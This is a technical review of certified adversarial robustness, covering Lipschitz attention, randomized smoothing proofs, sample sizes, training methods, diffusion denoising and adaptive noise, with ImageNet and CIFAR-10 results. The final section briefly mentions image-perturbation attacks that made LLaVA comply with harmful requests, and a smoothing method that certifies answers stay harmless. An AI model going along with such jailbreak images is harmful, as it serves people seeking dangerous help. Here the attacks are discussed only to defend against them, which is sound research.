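Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. Consider three tokens with one number each, x, s and −s. With all weight matrices set to 1, the first token gives the three tokens weights proportional to exp(x²), exp(xs) and exp(−xs). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. Raising x slightly moves weight from −s to s, and the output grows at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. This rate has no upper bound because s can be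 arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the constant finite. Layer normalization normally does this, but it amplifies changes without limit when the numbers within a token are nearly equal.

Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes for standard transformer components. One makes attention Lipschitz by replacing the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, but the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer changes every component. It compares tokens by the angle between them, centres them without the rescaling a transformer would also apply, and replaces the usual shortcuts around layers with weighted ones.

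These changes make the constant finite, but a useful certificate also needs a small bound that stays tight over dozens of layers, as the bound for orthogonal matrices does. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging the classifier's answers produces a Lipschitz function from any classifier, including a transformer.

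## Certifying by majority vote under Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing works with any kind of network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change can be, for a given vote, before the winning class could change, and used the result to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs.

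### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier, which takes an input and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + e) = c)

where the noise e adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every entry of x. Let p be the probability of the winning class, which is its share of the votes if the number of noisy copies is unlimited. If p is above 1/2, g returns the same class for every ℓ2 change shorter than

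R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.841 and 2.33 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The formula depends on f only through p, so f can be a network of any size and design.

The certificate applies to the majority-vote classifier g, not to the network f. For the small example network of the earlier sections, at the point (0.5, 0) with σ = 0.5, about 99.57% of the noisy copies keep their class, which gives a certified radius of 1.31. But f has a decision boundary inside that radius, at (1.05, −1.05), only 1.185 away. The region where f predicts the other class is a 135-degree wedge with its tip at that boundary point. Only 37.5% of the noisy copies of the boundary point land in the wedge, so the original class still wins the vote there.

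### From differential privacy to the exact radius

The first such certificate came from differential privacy, a method for hiding individual records in a database. It adds noise to a computation so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. For any two images x and x′ at most L apart, and any set S of outputs, the noise has to ensure that

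P(output in S at x) ≤ e^λ × P(output in S at x′) + τ

where λ and τ are small numbers that determine how strict the requirement is. Suppose class A has probability p_A at x and its strongest rival has p_B. At x′, class A then has at least (p_A − τ)/e^λ, and no rival has more than e^λ × p_B + τ. Class A therefore stays ahead if

p_A > e^(2λ) × p_B + (1 + e^λ) × τ

Lecuyer and colleagues applied the condition to the network's average scores instead of its votes. Their method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet network, but the radii it certified were small. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) reports that PixelDP certifies 22% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 2% at 0.5, and no ImageNet images at radius 1.

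The two numbers λ and τ describe only roughly how two overlapping Gaussians differ. According to Cohen and colleagues, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) used information theory to prove a stronger bound, but the certified radius was still smaller than necessary. For a vote of 99% to 1%, the privacy argument gives a radius of about 0.56σ, the information-theoretic argument about 1.91σ, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues 2.33σ.

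### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an attacker moves x by a vector v, so that the noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred at x + v. If we know only that A receives a share p of the votes at x, what is the smallest share it could receive at x + v?

1. The base classifier labels some region of the input space A. This region has probability p under the Gaussian at x. The worst case is the region of this kind with the lowest probability under the Gaussian at x + v.
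2. At a point z, the shifted Gaussian is denser than the original one by a factor of exp((v·(z − x) − ‖v‖²/2)/σ²). The factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v.
3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, the worst region consists of the points with the lowest factors. Any other region with probability p leaves out some of these points and includes some with higher factors. Swapping equal amounts of the two keeps p the same and lowers the probability after the shift.
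4. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v. Along any single direction, the noise is a normal number with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the region to have probability p.
5. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖v‖. Class A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖v‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

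With p = 0.99, for example, a shift of length σ can lower A's share to 90.8% but no further.

With more than two classes, the certified radius is R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes. This reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) when p_B = 1 − p_A. No proof that uses only these vote shares can give a larger radius, because a base classifier with flat decision boundaries could have the same shares, and its majority vote would change just beyond R. The bound may be conservative for real networks, since their boundaries are not flat.

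### The same bound as a Lipschitz property

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the radius by a Lipschitz argument, which connects it to the Lipschitz networks of the previous section. Although the base classifier jumps from one class to another as x moves, the vote share of each class changes smoothly. For any base classifier, it changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, per unit of distance. A class with 99% of the votes keeps its majority until it has lost 49 percentage points, so this rate guarantees a radius of 0.61σ.

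That is much less than 2.33σ because a nearly unanimous vote cannot change so fast. At a vote share of p, the fastest possible change is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This rate is again reached when the base classifier assigns the class to a half-space. At 99% it is only about 0.027/σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share corrects for this variation and gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base classifier. A class can lose its majority only if this function falls from Φ⁻¹(p) to 0, which requires moving the input a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

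### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample. Their certification procedure takes a noise level σ and an error probability α, usually 0.001:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which is a number that exceeds the true p with probability at most α.
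4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new copies because reusing the votes that selected the class would tend to overestimate its share. The confidence bound is the value of p at which a count at least this high would occur with probability α. If all n votes agree, pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n).

The finite number of samples limits the certified radius, even for a classifier that returns the same class for every noisy sample. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p of only 0.99993. The table lists the resulting maximum radius for σ = 0.5.

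| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies adds less to the certified radius, and when the vote is not unanimous, the radius approaches a limit. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.99. With the same share of 100,000 copies, it is just under 1.15. If the true share is 99%, the radius cannot exceed 1.16, however many copies are sampled.

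Prediction without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. The procedure counts the votes for the two leading classes and abstains if the lead could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where the winning class may get barely more than half of the votes. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer there, but a program that estimates its answer from a sample of the votes will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the class keeps a clear majority.

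### The 2019 ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network as the base classifier and certified 500 ImageNet test images, which took 110 seconds each. The table shows the best noise level for each ℓ2 radius. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

| Radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
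| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The published table lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2. But the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91, so the 19% certified accuracy must come from the network with σ = 1.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. The 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, although LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one run of the network instead of 100,000.

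### Training a base classifier for the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the vote is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that smoothing a network trained only on clean images with σ = 0.5 gives 0.4% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0, compared with 56.5% after training on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on images with the same noise as in certification, and later methods added to this.

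SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. For each training image, it searches within a given ℓ2 distance for the image that maximises

−log(average probability of the correct class over noisy copies)

and then trains the network on noisy versions of that image. It matters that the average comes before the logarithm. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one noisy copy and 0.0001 on another. The average probability is 0.495, close to a tie, and the loss is 0.70. Taking the logarithm first and then averaging gives 4.61. An attack on that second quantity can succeed by ruining a few copies completely, with little effect on the vote, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective.

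SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, which ignores the noise, helped noticeably less. The search for adversarial examples makes training slow, especially because it has to average over several noisy copies at every step.

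*MACER* (2020) trains without searching for adversarial examples. It estimates the certified radius of each correctly classified training image from the average class probabilities on noisy copies, and adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger radius. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) adds a penalty when the predictions for different noisy copies of an image disagree, since a larger majority gives a larger certified radius.

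Zhong and Tandon collected the published results for ImageNet, including those of DRT, which trains several networks that vote together, and added those of their own method, SPLITZ. SPLITZ adds the noise after the network's first layer instead of to the image. If the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of L near the image, a change to the image grows by at most a factor of L before the noise is added, so the certified radius is the usual radius divided by L.

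| Training method | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 43.0% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| MACER | 43.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Consistency | 44.0% | 34.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| DRT | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| SPLITZ | 43.2% | 38.6% | 31.2% | 23.9% |

Each entry is the best result across several noise levels, so no single network achieves a whole row. The figure for SmoothAdv at radius 2 is one percentage point lower than in the original paper. At radius 1 the methods perform almost equally, about seven points above training with noise alone. The differences are larger at radius 3, where SPLITZ and DRT certify about twice as many images as training with noise alone. Better results at radius 1 required a different base classifier, a large pretrained model with a denoiser in front of it, which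 the next section covers.

### Changes to every pixel

A Gaussian certificate says little about ℓ∞ changes to large images. If each of d entries changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only

ε = R/√d

per entry. For ImageNet √d is 388, and a radius of 1 covers changes of just 0.66/255, less than one brightness step. To cover 8/255, the radius would have to be 12.2. With 100,000 votes this takes σ of at least 3.2, which is noise more than three times as large as the whole brightness range.

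The loss is less serious on small images. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 this way, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. That is about three points more than the best interval-trained networks certify, although the guarantee is probabilistic. The method has no such advantage at 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Their best network certifies 25% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255.

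Better analysis of the same vote shares cannot enlarge the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes a Gaussian vote provably withstands, judging from the vote shares alone, form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. A d-dimensional cube with sides longer than 2R/√d has corners outside that ball, and for each corner, some base classifier with the same vote shares produces a different majority vote there. One alternative is to collect more information about the base classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), for example, also uses its votes under a second noise distribution. Another is to use a different noise distribution, but Lin and colleagues also refer to theoretical limits that keep ℓ∞ radii small.

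Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and reduces the noise by a factor of four. A classifier that recognises the small image at some σ could therefore handle the large one at 4σ, with four times the certified ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the radius per pixel, and with it the ℓ∞ guarantee, stays the same.

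### Faster certificates and what they guarantee

A certificate can take 100,000 runs of the network, so several teams have looked for faster methods. Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing does almost all of its sampling outside the network. It treats the layers before the last one as linear near the input, which makes the class scores under noise approximately normal. It then replaces the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution takes little time. The method counts how often each class has the highest probability, computes a confidence bound from the count, and uses that bound in the formula of Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet this took 10.8 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for ordinary sampling, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small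 single-board computer, it was up to 494 times faster.

The confidence bound in these certificates applies to the Dirichlet distribution and not to the network's votes, although Lin and colleagues describe the certificates as sound. Their theorem limits the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces when the scores vary little, but the certified radius does not account for this distance or for the error from treating the network as linear. The smoothing theorem does not apply to the approximation as a classifier either, because the theorem compares the votes of one fixed function at two inputs, and the approximation changes with the input.

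The paper's own results suggest a large gap between the approximation and the actual votes. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, accuracy at radius 0 is 85.4% under the paper's method and 8.4% under actual votes. The method's numbers may still be useful as estimates of stability, but they are not proofs about the majority vote.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee and state by how much. Their proxy certificate uses one noisy copy of the input and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images and choose the lowest value at which the proxy rarely accepts an image that the full certificate rejects.

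The proxy must wrongly approve images only rarely, even under attack. If it wrongly approves a share q of clean images, an attacker who can move every image by r can raise this share to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ), by the same argument as for votes. To keep the share below 5% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, q must not exceed 2.7%. At r = 0.75, q must not exceed 0.08%. A few hundred images are too few to establish a rate that low, and the standard version of the method gives no certificates at this radius.

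| ImageNet, 50-layer network, σ = 0.5 | Full certificate | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the network per image | 2,000 | 51 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |

Fifty of the 51 runs determine the predicted class, and the other is for the certificate. The proxy can also serve as a filter, so that the full certificate runs only on images the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination approves slightly more images than the full certificate does, some of them wrongly, and takes 829 runs on average.

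The proxy's 5% limit is an average over future inputs. Up to 50 of every 1,000 inputs may on average have a changed answer and still receive approval, and these errors may be concentrated in a rare class. With the full certificate, the chance of a false approval is at most 0.1% for each non-robust input. The proxy's limit also assumes that the original images, before any attack, resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could pick ones on which the proxy is wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as monitoring or auditing large datasets.

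### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A system may ignore some noisy copies, for instance because they are not valid inputs or because the network classifies them with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that counting only the remaining votes can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the system discards nine out of ten copies and one class receives 90% of the remaining votes. Only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to that class. The smoothing theorem limits how fast this 9% can change as the input moves, but the 90% also depends on how many copies the system keeps, which changes too.

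Their simplest counterexample uses σ = 1 and a network that takes a single number and chooses class 0 if it is negative and class 1 if it is positive. The system keeps a noisy copy only if the network is more than 90% confident, which here means below −1 or above 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the majority vote changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

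The correction is to count discarded copies in the total. Class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula for several classes gives

R = (1/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = (1/2) × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. This takes no extra runs of the network and leaves its predictions unchanged. Without such counts or some knowledge of the filter's shape, the shares among the remaining votes guarantee no radius at all.

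If the inputs a filter keeps form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, the usual formula is valid for the remaining votes. Clipping pixel values to the permitted range is also safe because it alters noisy copies without discarding any, so it counts as part of the base classifier. The inputs kept by a confidence filter generally don't form a convex set, and Khilji and colleagues found inputs for which a published system with such a filter changed its answer inside the radius the uncorrected formula gives.

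## Certifying large pretrained vision models by removing noise first

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, but most large pretrained models classify them badly. Retraining these models on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and customers who can only send images to a model over the internet cannot retrain it. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The system adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and counts the votes for each class.

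### Adding a denoiser

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed an ordinary 50-layer ImageNet network without changing it. The majority vote was right for 12% of images, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 4%. Putting a denoiser in front of the same network raised certified accuracy at that radius to 33%. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%.

The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. The denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender added, not the attacker's change, which the broken image-cleaning defences had to remove. If the denoiser works poorly, the votes agree less and the certified radius shrinks, but no certificate becomes false.

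Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser to reproduce the clean image, and then to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second stage uses gradients that pass through the classifier, so when they could not access a classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers. This lowered certified accuracy by only two points, to 31%. They also applied the method to commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Each noise level needed its own denoiser, and at radius 1 the best combination certified 14% of images, compared with 39% for networks trained with noise.

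### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, such a model receives images of the form

√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

and learns to recover the original image. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a fixed series of steps. Dividing the expression by √α gives the image plus noise with variance (1 − α)/α. To remove noise with standard deviation s, one therefore looks up the step at which

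(1 − α)/α = s²

multiplies the noisy image by √α and runs the model with the settings for that step. Diffusion models usually represent brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1 used for certified radii, so s = 2σ. The usual noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 correspond to α = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

A diffusion model generates a picture by estimating the clean image, mixing this estimate with the current image and a little fresh noise, and repeating this cycle hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The full process produces sharp details that may not have been in the original, and classifiers recognise its output less well. Stopping after one estimate is also much faster, since the running time of the full process grows with the number of steps, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised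 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes.

Denoising in several steps can be more accurate than denoising in one. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, and that of a smaller convolutional network from 35.8% to 53.8%. Each certificate uses thousands of noisy copies, so 35 runs per copy would take a great deal of computation.

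Diffusion models also make better denoisers than networks trained for one noise level. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with σ = 0.5, classification accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of noise.

### ImageNet results and the comparison with LipNeXt

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined two models that were already public, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. They certified 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares their results with those of the 2020 denoisers and the best earlier networks trained for smoothing.

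| ℓ2 radius | Earlier trained networks | 2020 denoiser | Diffusion model | σ for the diffusion model | Its clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 33% | 71.1% | 0.25 | 82.8% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 14% | 54.3% | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 6% | 38.1% | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | not reported | 29.5% | 1 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 23.4% | not reported | 13.1% | 1 | 60.0% |

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as better than trained networks up to radius 2, but in their reported results the advantage ends before 1.5. They suspect that at high noise levels the diffusion model fills in content from the wrong class.

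Part of the gain comes from the classifier's extra training data. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But the extra data is not essential, because the CIFAR-10 network reached 63.8% after a little further training on denoised images.

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the difference from the best deterministic result is large:

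| | Diffusion denoising | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Parameters | 857 million in two networks | 2 billion |
| Training for certification | none | from scratch, for this radius |
| Runs per certificate | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chance of certifying a non-robust image | at most 0.1% | none in exact arithmetic |

At the smaller radius of 36/255, LipNeXt reaches 41.2% certified accuracy. The diffusion method reaches 71.1% at radius 0.5, so it must reach at least that at 36/255, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion method because its classifier was trained on more data than LipNeXt.

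The method requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues report a time of 1.5 seconds per image for both networks, in batches of 32. 10,000 copies take about eight minutes if this is the time for a whole batch, or over four hours if it is the time for each copy. The classifier alone takes one run and is right on 88.6% of images, but it has no certificate.

Hu and colleagues object that any chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing this chance takes many more noisy copies. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because if σ = 0.5 and all 10,000 copies get the same label, lowering the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion only reduces the certified radius from 1.60 to about 1.43. The amount of computation smoothing needs is a more serious objection, and Hu and colleagues note that it has limited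 most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Each noise level suits only some radii. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5 but zero at radius 1, because the certified radius cannot exceed 0.80 with 10,000 noisy copies. With σ = 1, certificates reach radius 3, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only 50.0%.

The best noise level σ varies from image to image, but a system that chooses σ for each image needs a new proof. Suppose it uses σ = 1 for an image and certifies a radius of 1.2. If a small change to the image makes it switch to σ = 0.25, its prediction comes from a vote at the new noise level, which the certificate does not cover.

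Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the noise may vary as long as it stays constant near the image. If the system picks the same σ everywhere within a distance R_σ, and the vote with that σ has a certified radius of R_c, then the answer stays the same within

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Inside R_σ, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, and the answer of that classifier cannot change within R_c.

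To find R_σ, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of noise as a classification problem and smooth it too:

1. An estimator network looks at many copies of the image with noise of σ = 1 and votes for one of the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The usual formula turns this vote into R_σ.
2. The image classifier votes on new copies with the chosen level of noise, which gives the predicted class and R_c.

If R_σ is 0.8 and R_c is 1.2, the certified radius is 0.8. Both votes are estimated from random samples. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of their error probabilities, even if the failures are related. Each vote therefore gets half of the usual error probability of 0.001, which keeps the total within 0.001. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and a 99% majority, this lowers the classifier's radius only from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

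To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measured R_c on training images at each level, using 100 noisy copies. They then converted the radii into target probabilities proportional to exp(R_c). An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets a target of 0.71 for the middle level, while one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets only 0.36, because choosing the wrong level would reduce its radius by only 0.1. Measuring the radii for ImageNet took about 5,400 GPU hours.

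Earlier schemes for varying the noise had other drawbacks, which Sun and colleagues summarise:

- Wang and colleagues and Alfarra and colleagues stored regions of constant noise as test images arrived. A result could then depend on earlier images, and the system could not process images in parallel.
- Súkeník and colleagues let the noise vary continuously, but their proof permits only very small variation.
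- Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin, tries the noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate, which is often too large. Hard images need up to three rounds of sampling.

The next two tables give certified accuracy at several radii, where radius 0 means correct without any attack. "Dual, tuned" includes further training of the classifier with the estimator's noise levels. The results for CIFAR-10 are:

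| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 5.31% |
| Dual | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 3.54% |
| Dual, tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

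For ImageNet, the estimator chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual, tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise their relative gains over Multiscale. On CIFAR-10, these are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On ImageNet, they are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or between 2.8 and 7 percentage points in absolute terms, but Multiscale is 8.2 points ahead at radius 2.

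On ImageNet, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 without any tuning beats the tuned dual system at every listed radius up to 1.5, and σ = 1 beats it at radius 2. One reason is that the estimator works from heavily noised images, and its own radius limits the result when it is the smaller of the two. The dual system is therefore useful mainly when one classifier has to serve both small and large radii. Its certificates took 22.58 seconds each on average, 60% more than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

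The theorem also allows a different specialist classifier for each noise level, so the estimator can send each image to one of them. In a CIFAR-10 test with two specialists, improving the specialists improved the whole system.

### Certificates for models that read images and text

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certificates are best suited to the parts of a model that process a single input such as an image. Certifying the whole path from a combined image and text to a generated answer is still difficult, and existing methods certify narrower properties.

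CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and texts into lists of numbers called features. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the prompt whose features have the highest cosine similarity with those of the image. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the prompts are fixed, this is an ordinary image classifier, and smoothing can certify that the chosen label stays the same under small changes to the image. But every new prompt creates a new classifier, which would need its own certificates.

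*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reuses certificates from classifiers with similar prompts. The method estimates how often the old and new classifiers disagree on noisy copies of an image. If a class had at least 95% of the old votes and the classifiers disagree on at most 1% of copies, that class has at least 94% of the new votes. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.82 to 0.78. Showing that the classifiers rarely disagree takes few samples. If they agree on all of 1,000 copies, the disagreement rate is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence.

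Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image features themselves, so that several tasks can share one guarantee. Their smoothed encoder averages the features of many noisy copies. Let S be the average of (1 + cosine similarity)/2 between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, the smoothed features keep a cosine similarity with the clean ones of at least

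2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is larger than ε/σ. With S = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.57. To raise S, Xia and colleagues add a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, and leave the encoder unchanged.

This guarantee does not by itself ensure that the model's answer stays the same. Xia and colleagues define a certified radius for a cosine similarity of 0.5, which allows the features to rotate by 60 degrees. When the model chooses between two prompts, its answer is safe from a rotation of that size only if the clean image features lie within 30 degrees of the direction that separates the prompts. If a language model takes the features as input, its output might also change sharply after a much smaller rotation.

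*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a label for the answer when a model responds in free text. The method keeps the text prompt fixed, adds noise to the image many times and uses a second language model to label each answer as harmful or harmless. No change to the image within the usual radius can change the majority label. The same approach works when the labels are a robot's fixed set of commands or groups of answers with the same meaning.

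They tested it with LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on harmful requests that come with an image. Earlier attacks had made such models comply by altering the image. They show four requests in detail, and for one of them they could not certify a harmless answer because the model mostly complied even without an attack. With 100 noisy copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards and gave about half the radius of 10,000 copies.

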